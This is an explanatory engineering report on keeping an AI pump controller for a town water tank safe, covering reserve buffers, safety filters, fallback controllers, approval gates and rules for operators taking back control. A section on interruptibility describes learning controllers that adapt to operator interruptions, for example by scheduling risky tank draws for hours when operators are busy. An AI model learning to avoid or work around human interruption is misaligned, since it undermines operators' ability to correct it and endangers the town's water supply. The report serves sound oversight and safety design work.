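Grid studies mostly favour buffers that vary over fixed ones. *Adaptive Robust Optimization with Dynamic Uncertainty Sets for Multi-Period Economic Dispatch* (2014) found that uncertainty sets that tracked changes in wind across time and place gave a better trade-off between cost and reliability than fixed sets. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues met their 90 percent target in most areas with less reserve than a fixed rule required. *Dynamic Reserve* (2026) describes how MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, now uses machine-learned forecasts of uncertainty to set reserve requirements.

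Early results from a new tool for setting reserve in Britain pointed to an average of 300 MW less reserve in each settlement period, according to *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs*, from the national grid operator, NESO. NESO planned to run the tool alongside the old one for up to a year before relying on it, and has since reported reductions of hundreds of megawatts per period. But a smaller reserve is an improvement only if shortages have not become more common, which neither figure measures.

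Passagem dos Santos and Algarvio trained a neural network on Spanish data from 2014 to 2023 and tested it on 2024. The network improved the use of upward reserve by almost 22 percent and of downward reserve by 11 percent. They also conclude that Spain spent four times more than necessary, because it used only about a quarter of its reserved capacity on average. That conclusion would hold only for an operator who knew the next day's errors in advance. Even with normally distributed errors and a correctly sized buffer of 1,396 m³, the tank would use only 17 percent of the buffer on average.

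### A two-year test on Texas data

The most informative recent test is by Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift*. They simulated the reserves that different methods would have set, using hourly records from ERCOT's grid, which was run by people and conventional software. The error in each hour was the difference between forecast and actual demand, after subtracting wind and solar power.

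A machine-learning model predicted a range for each hour that should have contained 90 percent of errors, with 5 percent above it and 5 percent below. The researchers trained it on 2022 and 2023, then ran it through 2024 and 2025 in date order, retraining it every month. In other versions, they added a correction that responds to misses. In its simplest form, the correction is:

new *α* = old *α* + 0.005 × (target miss rate − observed miss rate)

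Here *α* is the miss rate that the method uses to set the reserve. After a day with too many misses, *α* falls and the reserve grows. Operators must set each day's reserve before the previous day ends, so a day's result first affects the reserve two days later.

| Method | Hours with too little upward reserve | Hours with too little downward reserve | Average total reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without correction | 9.27% | 4.95% | 7,535 MW |
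| Correction for all misses together | About 6.4% | About 3.3% | 8,542 MW |
| Separate corrections for each direction | 4.85% | 4.60% | 8,571 MW |
| Separate corrections for each direction and hour of the day | 4.96% | 4.67% | 8,771 MW |

Without correction, the model covered only 85.79 percent of hours despite monthly retraining, and shortages were nearly twice as frequent as intended. Correcting for all misses together raised coverage to about 90 percent, but there were still too many shortages, offset by fewer surpluses. Correcting shortages and surpluses separately fixed this but required about 14 percent more reserve than the uncorrected model. Miss rates still reached 8.67 percent at some hours of the day, and correcting each hour separately reduced the highest rate to 5.64 percent.

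Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues also tried sizing the reserve by the average shortfall left after operators had used it, which reflects how large shortfalls are as well as how often they occur. They set a target of 55 MW for the average remaining shortage. The uncorrected model left 73 MW, while the corrected one came within 2 MW of the target and used 5.3 percent less reserve in total. Much of the uncorrected model's reserve covered surpluses rather than shortages.

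The study proves that the average miss rate approaches its target over time, even when conditions change. But with the study's settings, the proof allows a gap of more than 25 percentage points between the two after two years, so the measured results are far more persuasive than the guarantee. The study leaves out equipment outages and limits on moving power across the grid, and it does not calculate costs.

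The method would be much harder to apply to the tank. ERCOT's data supplied 24 results a day, and about one in ten was a miss. A tank with a 0.1 percent target would go almost three years between misses on average, even if the controller tested the buffer every night, so the correction would have very few misses to respond to. The utility could count smaller errors instead, such as those above 987 m³, but the fat-tailed example shows that these may reveal little about the largest errors.

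A varying buffer for the tank should have a fixed minimum, large enough for the worst single failure, and grow when the forecast is uncertain. A program other than the AI controller should estimate that uncertainty. Otherwise, an overconfident controller would shrink its own buffer on the nights when its forecast was most likely to be wrong.

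## Making the controller keep within the buffer

A buffer protects the town only if the AI controller doesn't draw on it. The simplest way to encourage this is to add a penalty to the controller's objective whenever the tank runs low. But a penalty can't guarantee that the controller will keep to the limit, so engineers also enforce the limit with a separate program, such as a safety filter.

### Why a penalty does not guarantee a limit

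Many AI controllers learn by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher total reward. Designers can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the tank falls below its buffered limit. The controller then trades the penalty off against the savings.

Suppose a plan would save €100 on electricity and a breach carries a €10,000 penalty. The plan looks worthwhile whenever the controller estimates the chance of a breach at less than 1 percent. A penalty of €1 million would lower that threshold to 0.01 percent, but three years of records cover only about 1,100 evenings, too few to estimate such a small chance reliably. If the controller wrongly estimated the chance at zero, no penalty would be large enough to change its choice.

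Malik (2026) similarly argues in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* that, even with large penalties, a grid controller may choose unsafe actions while it is exploring or in conditions it never met in training. Some designers instead train the controller to keep its expected safety cost below a threshold, as in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026). This restrains only the average, so a controller could meet a limit of one breach a year and still have that breach during a fire.

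Schoellig, Müller and colleagues explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) that in convex problems (a well-behaved class of optimisation problems), a large enough linear penalty gives the same answer as a hard limit whenever the limit can be met. This result applies to software that solves the optimisation problem exactly, but a neural network trained on penalties finds only an approximate solution, which is probably least accurate in the rare conditions where the limit matters most.

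### Why enforcement belongs in a separate program

A program that only checks commands can be far simpler than the controller, so engineers can test it more thoroughly and sometimes prove that it works. They also don't have to rebuild it every time they retrain the controller.

Google's data centre cooling is an early example. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) says that Google and DeepMind began in 2016 with a system that only made recommendations. The trade publication Cooling Post describes the later version, which controls the cooling. Every five minutes, AI software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors and picks the actions that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system verifies these actions before carrying them out, so a mistake by the AI doesn't reach the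 chillers unchecked.

The two programs also need to differ in design. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital controls in nuclear plants suggests that when several safeguards fail at once, the main cause is a software fault shared by identical copies. The established defence is to design each safeguard differently. A water utility would therefore gain very little by using a second copy of its AI controller to check the first.

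### Fixed bounds on commands

The simplest check limits the controller's commands. For example, the utility might forbid the controller from leaving the pumps off for more than three hours, or from planning a net draw (the water the town uses minus the water the pumps add) of more than 350 m³ in any hour. The check only compares two numbers and needs no forecast.

But a bound that ignores the tank's level will be too strict when the tank is full or too loose when it is low. A net draw of 350 m³ an hour is harmless with 9,000 m³ in the tank. Now suppose the buffered limit is 3,854 m³, the level for 0.1 percent risk in the earlier sizing example. If the tank holds 4,854 m³, the same draw would break that limit in the third hour, even though every command stayed within its bound.

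### Making the smallest correction

A safety filter can take the level into account. Let *h* be the distance to the buffered limit, in this case the volume of water above it. Schoellig and colleagues describe a rule called a control barrier condition, which restricts how quickly the system may use up this distance. In its simplest form, it is:

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *h*(now)

Here *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining distance that the controller may use in one step. If the controller proposes a command *u*₀, the filter looks for the command *u* that minimises (*u* − *u*₀)² while satisfying the condition. A command that already satisfies the condition passes unchanged.

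With 4,854 m³ in the tank, *h* is 1,000 m³. If *γ* = 0.2, at least 800 m³ must remain above the buffered limit after an hour, so the net draw may be at most 200 m³. If the controller proposes a net draw of 350 m³, the filter cuts it to 200 m³. The filter cannot change how much water the town uses, so it pumps an extra 150 m³ into the tank, for example by running a 300 m³-an-hour pump for thirty minutes.

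The table follows the tank for five hours in which the controller keeps proposing 350 m³:

| Hour | Distance to the limit at the start | Largest draw the filter permits | Level at the end | Level without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 m³ | 200 m³ | 4,654 m³ | 4,504 m³ |
| 2 | 800 m³ | 160 m³ | 4,494 m³ | 4,154 m³ |
| 3 | 640 m³ | 128 m³ | 4,366 m³ | 3,804 m³ |
| 4 | 512 m³ | 102 m³ | 4,264 m³ | 3,454 m³ |
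| 5 | 410 m³ | 82 m³ | 4,182 m³ | 3,104 m³ |

After *n* hours, at least (1 − *γ*)ⁿ of the original distance remains. This share never reaches zero, so the tank can approach the buffered limit but not cross it, as long as the filter's model is right and the pumps can carry out the filter's commands.

*γ* determines how early the filter intervenes. With *γ* = 1, it would allow a draw of the whole 1,000 m³ in an hour and then forbid any more. With *γ* = 0.2, it trims a 350 m³ draw once the tank is less than 1,750 m³ above the buffered limit. This second setting is more cautious than the perfect filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), which intervenes only if the proposed action would lead to a state from which safety can no longer be guaranteed. A utility that chooses a small *γ* is in effect adding to its buffer, so it loses some of the savings.

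### Checking that a safe return path exists

The barrier condition checks only one step ahead, so it may block a command too late. Suppose that from six to ten every morning, the town uses 150 m³ an hour more than all the pumps can deliver. To stay above its buffered limit until ten, the tank must be at least 600 m³ above it at six. At five it is exactly 600 m³ above, and the controller proposes a net draw of 100 m³ over the next hour. The barrier condition permits 120 m³, so the filter lets the command through. By ten the tank is 100 m³ below the buffered limit, even though every pump has been running since six.

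Malik's simulated grid had a similar problem. A separate program, which Malik calls a safety shield, simulated each proposed action one step ahead and rejected any that would overload a line. A trained controller kept the grid running for an average of 164 out of 200 steps without the shield and 188 with it. But when the shield had to correct random commands, the grid lasted only 102 steps. This result is hard to reconcile with how Malik presents safety, as independent of the quality of the controller.

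A predictive check looks further ahead. Before passing a command, the program simulates its effect and checks whether the system could still return to a state in which it can remain safe. For the tank, it simulates following the proposed command until six and then running every pump until ten, when demand eases and the pumps can keep up again. The tank ends the simulation 100 m³ below the buffered limit, so the program rejects the command at five, while there is still time to act.

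Schoellig and colleagues distinguish two responses to a failed check. A predictive safety filter makes the smallest change that still allows a return to safety, which here means cutting the net draw from 100 m³ to zero. Model predictive shielding carries out a fixed backup plan, such as running every pump at once. If that added 100 m³ by six, the tank would be 100 m³ above its limit at ten rather than exactly at it. The filter preserves more of the controller's plan, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, while shielding only has to run a simulation.

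Predictive checks can also block harmless plans. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, point out that many of these checks test whether the system could switch to its backup plan almost immediately, rather than whether the original plan is safe. They simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket where it could shelter from a moving obstacle. A method called gatekeeper, which checked many possible times for switching to the backup, left the robot's own commands unchanged in 87.5 percent of steps, and the robot reached its goal. Model predictive shielding left 55.3 percent unchanged, and a barrier-based method left 28.8 percent. With both of these methods, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. These are averages of only five simulated trials, but a utility should expect the same trade-off. Operators who repeatedly see a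 filter block sensible plans may ask for it to be turned off.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The fourth method, known as the Simplex architecture, replaces the whole controller when the system gets too close to danger, rather than changing individual commands. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first developed it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

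The water utility already has a suitable safe controller in its fallback state, the old level-based rule. The rule doesn't account for electricity prices, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller doesn't have to do everything the advanced one can.

The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. The tank needs 4,454 m³ at six to get through the morning peak, so a single switching level for the whole day would have to be at least that high, although much less would be enough at noon. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, identify this inflexibility as the main weakness of Simplex, which lets the advanced controller operate only in conditions from which engineers have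 shown that the safe controller can recover. They propose calculating those conditions during operation and choosing among several safe controllers. For the tank, a switching level that varied with the time of day would provide much of the same benefit.

The utility also needs a rule for switching back to the AI controller. If it regained control as soon as the level rose above 4,454 m³, it might stop the pumps and trigger another switch within minutes. Requiring the tank to recover several hundred cubic metres first would prevent this.

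A weaker approach uses a trusted controller only as a benchmark. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) requires a learned controller's safety risk to be no more than (1 + *λ*) times that of a traditional one, so with *λ* = 0.1 it may take at most 10 percent more risk. But the risk measure combines the water level's distance from normal with a penalty for pumping power, so this limit doesn't by itself keep the water in the tank above a particular level.

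### Where the methods break

| | Wrong model | Faulty level sensor | Conflicting limits | No feasible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | Engineers may have set the bound too loosely | Still works if it ignores the level | Two bounds may leave no permitted command | Does not notice |
| Smallest correction | Permits too large a draw | Calculates from the wrong level | The calculation has no solution | The calculation has no solution |
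| Predictive check | Finds a return path that does not exist | Starts the path at the wrong level | May find no path | May warn in advance, but not of a sudden event |
| Simpler controller | Switches too late | May never switch | Follows its own rule and may break another limit | Takes control, but cannot keep the limit either |

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a filter's guarantee is only as good as its model, its assumptions about uncertainty and the set of states it treats as safe. Suppose the predictive check started the pumps at five, but one was worn and delivered 240 m³ an hour instead of 300. Over five hours the tank would receive 300 m³ less than predicted and end up 200 m³ below its buffered limit instead of 100 m³ above it.

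The correction can be inexact. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) discusses a voltage-control system with a layer that moves each unsafe command to the nearest safe one. The largest remaining violation was 0.0104 per unit, or about 1 percent of the nominal voltage. This was within the ±5 percent operating band, but the review concludes that such a layer offers no hard guarantee without a further fallback.

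Schoellig and colleagues describe filters that assume the worst error within a stated range. If demand could exceed the forecast by 400 m³ in an hour, such a filter would require a planned gain of 200 m³ for the tank in the first example, so that the worst case was a loss of 200 m³. The utility would then be guarding against forecast errors twice, because the buffer already exists to absorb them. It would do better to let the buffer cover errors in the demand forecast and have the filter allow for errors in its model of the pumps. The tank would then occasionally dip below the buffered limit when demand was unusually high.

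Even with a perfect model, the controller can breach the buffer if a sensor is faulty. If the level gauge stuck at 4,854 m³, the barrier condition would permit a net draw of 200 m³ every hour indefinitely. At that rate, the tank would reach its buffered limit after five hours and its hard limit after about fourteen. A separate filter would not prevent this if it read the same gauge as the controller. The utility could install a second gauge of a different type, or compare the change in level with the water flowing in and out. It should also keep a fixed limit on how long the pumps may stay off, because that would work even if every gauge failed.

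Limits conflict when a command that satisfies one breaks another. Refilling the tank may mean draining the clearwell at the treatment plant, which has its own limit. If both are low, the tank's filter requires pumping and the clearwell's filter blocks it. Schoellig and colleagues describe the common remedy of allowing small violations but penalising them, with the penalty's linear and quadratic terms weighted to discourage large ones. Penalties are easier to defend here because the program uses them only to choose the least bad violation when it cannot respect every limit. Someone still has to decide in advance whether the tank or the clearwell matters more.

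Sometimes no command will work. If firefighters and the town together use 600 m³ an hour more than the pumps can deliver, no pump schedule will keep the net draw to 200 m³. Kim and colleagues note that setting a safety limit does not ensure that an available command can prevent a future violation. The filter therefore needs a prepared response, such as running every pump and raising an alarm. The worst design would pass the controller's original command through whenever the calculation failed, because that would remove the protection when it is needed.

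Even a filter that keeps the system within its limit may make it behave oddly. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that barrier filters can make a system cycle repeatedly or get stuck in an unwanted resting state. For example, the tank might hover just above its buffered limit all night because the controller keeps trying to drain it and the filter keeps stopping it. Jäger and colleagues add that filters can chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth, which would wear out the pumps.

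### How a controller can adapt to being interrupted

If a controller keeps learning while in service, its training data will include the times an operator stopped it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which its owners consider more important. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The robot learns to stay indoors because the interruptions have made carrying boxes less rewarding than sorting them.

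A tank controller might learn something similar from takeovers. If operators interrupt whenever the tank drains early in the evening, training will favour plans that they don't interrupt. Some of these plans will be safer, but others may drain the tank just as far at three in the morning, when the operators are busy elsewhere. The controller needs no concept of an operator to learn this, only which schedules earn more reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, formally model such cases, in which the learner chooses an action but a separate rule determines what happens. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that a learner that ignores this rule will generally make worse decisions by its own measure, so it has an incentive to adapt.

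Whether a controller adapts in this way depends on how it learns. Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both update the estimated value of an action towards a target, where *d* is the weight given to future rewards:

Q-learning: reward + *d* × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + *d* × (value of the next action that actually occurs)

Suppose that after an hour with the pumps off, the controller's best next action is worth 100, while the pumping an operator would impose is worth 20. If operators step in half the time, Q-learning values the next step at 100 and Sarsa values it at 60 on average. A controller using Sarsa would then prefer a different plan worth 80, while one using Q-learning would not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run it learns to act as though nobody would interrupt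 it again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible unless its updates use the action the controller would have chosen itself.

The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, which a stop button that always works could prevent. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail some of the time, with the chance of failure shrinking towards zero as learning continues. No water utility should accept such a button on real pumps. A utility could instead do this training in a simulator, or stop the controller from learning while it is in service.

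Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted evenings from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. The controller would lose many of its examples of evenings that went wrong.

They also leave open whether every algorithm can be made safely interruptible, and mention methods that search directly for a good policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists one family of these, policy gradient methods, as not safely interruptible without modification. Malik trained the grid controllers with a method from this family, so the limitation is relevant to infrastructure. When several controllers learn together, interruptions can also change the joint behaviour they learn, according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

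Automatic filters call for the opposite approach. A filter applies the same rule every night, so the controller can usefully plan around it, whereas a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends including the filter in training, so that the controller learns in the system it will run and can avoid unsafe states while it learns. But if a person later grants a limit override, the controller may enter a range of tank levels that it has never managed. The utility should therefore train and test it at those levels in simulation first.

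### An experiment with an approval gate

A separate program can also act as a gate that enforces approval rules. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (April 2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues tested such a gate on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. In a setting shared with people, the gate blocked every medium- or high-risk request that lacked approval. Without it, all of these requests went ahead.

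This shows that the software followed its instructions, which is worth checking but not very surprising. Qin and colleagues drew the approvals at random, without human involvement, and state that they tested the gate rather than human judgement. The gate would also pass every request that a tired operator approved without reading.

They also report that the full system intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions before they began, as did two other designs that only checked requests in advance. But the full system also monitored actions under way and detected 61.3 percent of the violations that arose then, while the other two designs detected none. A utility would likewise need to keep checking a pumping plan after approving it, in case a main burst.

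The monitor missed the remaining 38.7 percent of violations largely because of the sensitivity Qin and colleagues had chosen. At the highest sensitivity, it caught 96.4 percent. They warn that this would cause more false alarms, but they don't report how many, so a utility can't use the experiment to choose a setting.

Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can bypass the gate. The proof assumes that every command passes through the gate, and that the rules are complete and don't contradict one another. Water utilities may not meet the first condition, because a pump often has a local switch and may have a remote connection for its supplier. Engineers would need to find all of these routes around the gate before relying on the proof.

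If the gate crashes, the system stops all actions by default. Qin and colleagues accept that this could cause failures when time is short. Stopping may be sensible for a robot arm, but at the water utility it could leave the pumps off while the town emptied the tank. If the gate fails there, the pumps should return to the fallback state until someone repairs the gate.

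## Writing the rule for taking control from the AI

A filter or gate can put the pumps into their fallback state automatically, but only for faults its designers foresaw. An operator who hears a pump grinding, or sees the tank level falling when it should be rising, must be able to do the same by hand. A takeover rule sets out when staff may take control from the AI and how they give it back.

The law specifies little of what the rule must contain. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a way to stop the system but leaves the details to companies. Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires even less. An earlier draft would have required companies to be able to disable an AI system that controls critical infrastructure and return to human control within a reasonable time. The final version requires only a risk management policy, written after the system is in service, so a utility could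 probably comply without ever testing a way to stop its AI controller.

### What the rule must state

For the water utility, a short version of the rule might look like this:

| The rule must state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who may act | Any operator on shift, without asking a supervisor |
| On what trigger | The operator suspects a fault, two level gauges disagree, or the forecast error passes a set limit |
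| Into which fallback state | The old level-based rule, or a fixed pumping timetable if the level gauge is suspect |
| For how long | Until the AI passes its checks, with a supervisor's review within four hours |
| Who may return control to the AI | The shift supervisor, with the operator's agreement |

The operator on shift may be alone at night and unable to reach the supplier. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guidance of December 2025, therefore advises owners to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be switched off, and to keep control over switching them off.

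Any listed trigger should be enough to justify a takeover, but staff should also be able to take over without one. Otherwise they would have no authority in a situation that nobody had imagined, which is when a person is most useful.

The right fallback depends on what has failed. If the level gauge sticks at a high reading, the old level-based rule will leave the pumps off, just as the AI did. Running the pumps on a timetable that ignores the gauge may send some water down the overflow pipe, but it keeps the mains under pressure.

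A time limit on a takeover can set when people must review it or when the AI automatically regains control. Automatic return is dangerous because the operator who stopped the controller may be working on a pump when the software restarts it. The four hours in the table are therefore a deadline for review. A second person should also agree before the AI regains control, since returning control can nearly always wait and usually makes operation less cautious.

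### Whether the operator must give a reason first

A rule that requires operators to give a reason before taking control can be hard to follow, because they often notice trouble before they can explain it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses, but something like a smell of hot insulation is hard to record on a written form. Filling in the form also takes time, and an operator who expects to have to defend the decision may wait for more readings while the problem gets worse.

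On the other hand, an operator who distrusts the controller could stop it on every shift, leaving the utility paying for software it hardly used. If nobody recorded why the operator stopped it, engineers could not tell whether a gauge was faulty or the operator was just nervous, and a real fault might return the next night. An intruder with a stolen operator account could stop the controller just as easily. The operator may also be wrong that manual control is safer, especially after a year without running the pumps by hand.

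Most of these objections apply to never giving a reason. They are much weaker if the operator stops the controller at once and explains why before the end of the shift, while the software logs the time, the tank level and the AI's last commands. Supervisors can then look for patterns, such as one operator who stops the controller ten times as often as the others. But if they punish stops that turn out to be unnecessary, operators will hesitate to stop the controller the next time.

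This freedom should cover only switching to a tested fallback state. Cutting power to the pumps or closing a main valve has its own worst case, so the utility should decide in advance who may do it.

### Handing over control

A handover can go wrong even if the decision to stop was right. It has five steps:

1. **Hold the outputs.** The plant stops accepting new commands from the AI and keeps the equipment at its present settings. This should last minutes at most. If the AI's last command turned every pump off, holding it would continue to drain the tank.
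2. **Match the settings.** Before the switch, the manual or conventional control must call for what the equipment is already doing. If the AI has a pump at 80 percent speed and the manual dial is at 30 percent, the pump will slow abruptly and may send a damaging pressure wave through the pipes.
3. **Confirm the state of the equipment.** A control screen may show that the software told a valve to open, rather than that it opened. The operator should check flows, motor currents and a second level gauge, and make sure that no remote connection can still send commands.
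4. **Start the fallback and tell the people it affects.** The treatment plant, for example, needs to know that the pumps are about to draw more water from its clearwell.
5. **Restore the AI only after checks.**

Matching can be difficult for conventional controllers, which often calculate their output as:

output = gain × present error + accumulated correction

The accumulated correction grows for as long as an error persists. If the conventional controller runs in the background while the AI operates the pump, this term may become very large and drive the pump to full speed as soon as the controller takes over. Engineers usually prevent this by resetting the term at the moment control switches. If the pump is at 80 percent and the first term is 10 percent, they set the accumulated correction to 70 percent so the pump's speed doesn't jump.

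Google's cooling controller had several of these features by 2018. According to Gamble and Gao, data centre staff could leave AI mode at any time and return to the on-site rules. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system automatically moved to a neutral state. It also smoothed each transfer of control to avoid sudden changes. Gamble and Gao don't report how often staff took control or how well the transfers went.

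The utility should find and fix the cause of the problem before restoring the AI. The controller can then run in shadow mode for a few hours, calculating commands without sending them, while the operator compares them with what the pumps are doing. This would reveal, for example, whether the controller was still following its plan from before the takeover. The settings have to match again when control returns to the AI, and someone should watch the first few cycles.

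### When stopping causes harm

A badly timed takeover can do more damage than the fault that prompted it. It can interrupt a refill, and it may also leave both pumps off if the AI is halfway through switching from one to the other.

Recent failures in the American grid show how a fallback can spread a disturbance. Conventional protection equipment, not AI, controlled the response in these cases. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure disabled a 230 kV power line in Northern Virginia, and nearby data centres switched to backup power. This removed 2,970 MW of demand from the grid, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. The voltage rose, and a second group of data centres, using 1,099 MW, disconnected in response. Henry's *Large Load Risk* adds that the grid's frequency spiked.

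Each data centre had a sensible fallback for its own servers, but too many switched to it at once. AI controllers could create a similar problem. If many water utilities bought the same controller and a shared fault made them stop it on the same evening, their old rules might start hundreds of pumps when electricity was already scarce. Utilities with enough water in their tanks could stagger the restart. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that is not law, is aimed at developers of the most advanced AI models. Its measures also include moving an operation to a backup system, and it mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

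The return from a fallback needs planning too. In an earlier Virginia event, voltage rose to 1.07 times its nominal level, and grid operators had to disconnect equipment to bring it down, according to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. About 1,260 MW of the lost demand did not return to the grid for hours. Power Magazine explains that some data centres count voltage disturbances, typically switch to backup after three in a minute, and remain there until someone manually reconnects them. A manual return prevents equipment from switching back and forth, but the rule has to name someone who will be available to do it.

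### The Right-to-Override study

Operators are not the only people with a reason to stop an AI controller. A pumping schedule might keep the tank safe and still leave the streets at the top of a hill with weak pressure every evening. No operator would call this an emergency, and the residents can't reach the controls. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes three levels of authority to cover both kinds of problem:

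| | Operator stop | Municipal pause | Civic board hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Duty engineers | A designated municipal controller | A standing board with community representatives |
| Grounds | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | A measure of equity, accessibility or service quality passes its threshold | Harm that is material, persistent or systemic |
| Longest duration | 4 hours | 72 hours | 30 days |

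Any resident may ask for an override, but only the municipal controller or the board can grant longer overrides. Overrides must normally cite a measure that has passed its threshold. However, engineers may stop the system before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. This exception supports letting the operator act first and explain later. Each override is followed by a public notice and a report.

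Mushkani suggests default thresholds and leaves cities to set their own. One is a predicted hazard rate of 0.0001 an hour, or about one hazardous event every 14 months. Another is 30 minutes of lost accessibility in a day. The third is a disparity ratio of 1.2:

disparity = (harm to a group ÷ its normal demand) ÷ (harm to everyone else ÷ their normal demand)

At 1.2, the group loses 20 percent more of its supply than other customers do. The value for a fourth trigger, poor service quality, depends on the service.

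An override may lead only to a fallback state that engineers have already validated. For power cuts, the fallback is a rotation that limits how unequally the cuts are shared and exempts clinics and lifts. The choice of which power stations run uses no machine learning. Occupied buildings stay between 20°C and 24°C, with enough ventilation. Traffic signals return to a fixed plan with a pedestrian phase in every cycle and priority for buses.

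Mushkani simulated all three services with synthetic data:

| Simulation | Without the override | With the override | Efficiency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Disparity of 5.61 against protected customers | Disparity of 0.69 | No change in total cuts, which Mushkani held at 76.51 MWh |
| Heating a community centre | Two hours of discomfort for older visitors | None | 77 kWh, or 1.1% more energy |
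| Traffic signals | Median pedestrian wait of 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds, or 12%, more delay for the average vehicle |

In the load-shedding case, protected customers, who have medical or accessibility needs, used about a quarter of the power but took 65 percent of the cuts without the override. The override reduced their loss from 49.72 to 14.22 MWh and raised everyone else's from 26.78 to 62.29 MWh. Because Mushkani fixed the total cut, we can't tell from the simulation whether a fairer rotation would require larger cuts on a real network.

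In the heating case, the controller began lowering the temperature at eight although visitors stayed until ten, and the override let staff correct this. In the traffic case, the override saved the average pedestrian 48.2 seconds. Counting one person per vehicle and leaving out the buses, it would therefore save time overall unless vehicles outnumbered pedestrians by more than eight to one. The buses' average deviation from their intended spacing also fell, from 1.59 to 0.87 minutes.

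These benefits depend heavily on the controllers Mushkani chose for comparison. The load-shedding controller's cost formula disadvantaged protected customers, and the traffic controller kept pedestrians waiting far beyond the 60 seconds that trigger an override. A city with a controller like these should fix it, because needing an override every day means the controller lacks a constraint.

The simulations also don't test the three levels of authority. They compare an ordinary controller with a fallback, so they provide no evidence that four hours is better than eight, or that a civic board would decide well. Municipal staff and community organisations helped choose the measures and fallbacks, but they supplied no operating data and endorsed none of the thresholds. Mushkani presents the results as estimates of relative effects rather than forecasts for any city. The proposal limits how long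 each stop may last but doesn't specify who returns control or after what checks, so a utility would have to add those rules itself.

### Two models of when to switch

Mushkani set the thresholds by judgement. Two 2026 papers instead try to calculate when a person should take control by weighing the harm from leaving the AI in charge against the drawbacks of switching.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, start from the idea that errors cluster. A stuck gauge, for example, might lead a controller to make one bad decision after another. In their model, the expected rate of incidents is:

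rate = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × effect of recent incidents

Each incident raises the last term, which then fades. When a person is in control, checking the AI's work can break the chain but can't reduce the baseline. Human operation costs more, and each switch carries a fee. Yan and colleagues trained software to decide when to switch, and in simulation it scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. They then changed one assumption at a time:

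| Assumption | Human control time if the AI starts | Human control time if the person starts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Earlier incidents have half the effect | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Earlier incidents have 1.5 times the effect | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Fixed cost of human operation 25% lower | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Fixed cost of human operation 25% higher | 13.7% | 19.1% |

More clustering therefore justifies more human control, while higher staff costs justify less. When the AI started in control, raising the human cost from the lower to the higher value increased the average number of incidents per run from 5.05 to 6.20. The software was working as designed, since its objective permitted more incidents in exchange for savings on staff. A utility using such a model would need to decide how many more incidents it would accept to save on staff.

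Doubling the switching fee made both the person and the AI more likely to keep control once they had it. The share of time under human control rose to 82.5 percent when the person started in control, but fell slightly, to 43.0 percent, when the AI did. An awkward handover procedure could have the same effect in a control room, leaving the AI in charge only because it started in control.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, concentrate on whether the person will act at all. Let *p* be the chance that the person carries out a worthwhile takeover without a request from the AI, and *D* the future cost that human control would avoid. Taking over costs the person *h*, in attention for example, and a request from the AI costs a further *a*. There are two ways to transfer control:

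- An unrequested takeover saves *pD* on average and costs *h*, so it is worthwhile if *D* ≥ *h*/*p*.
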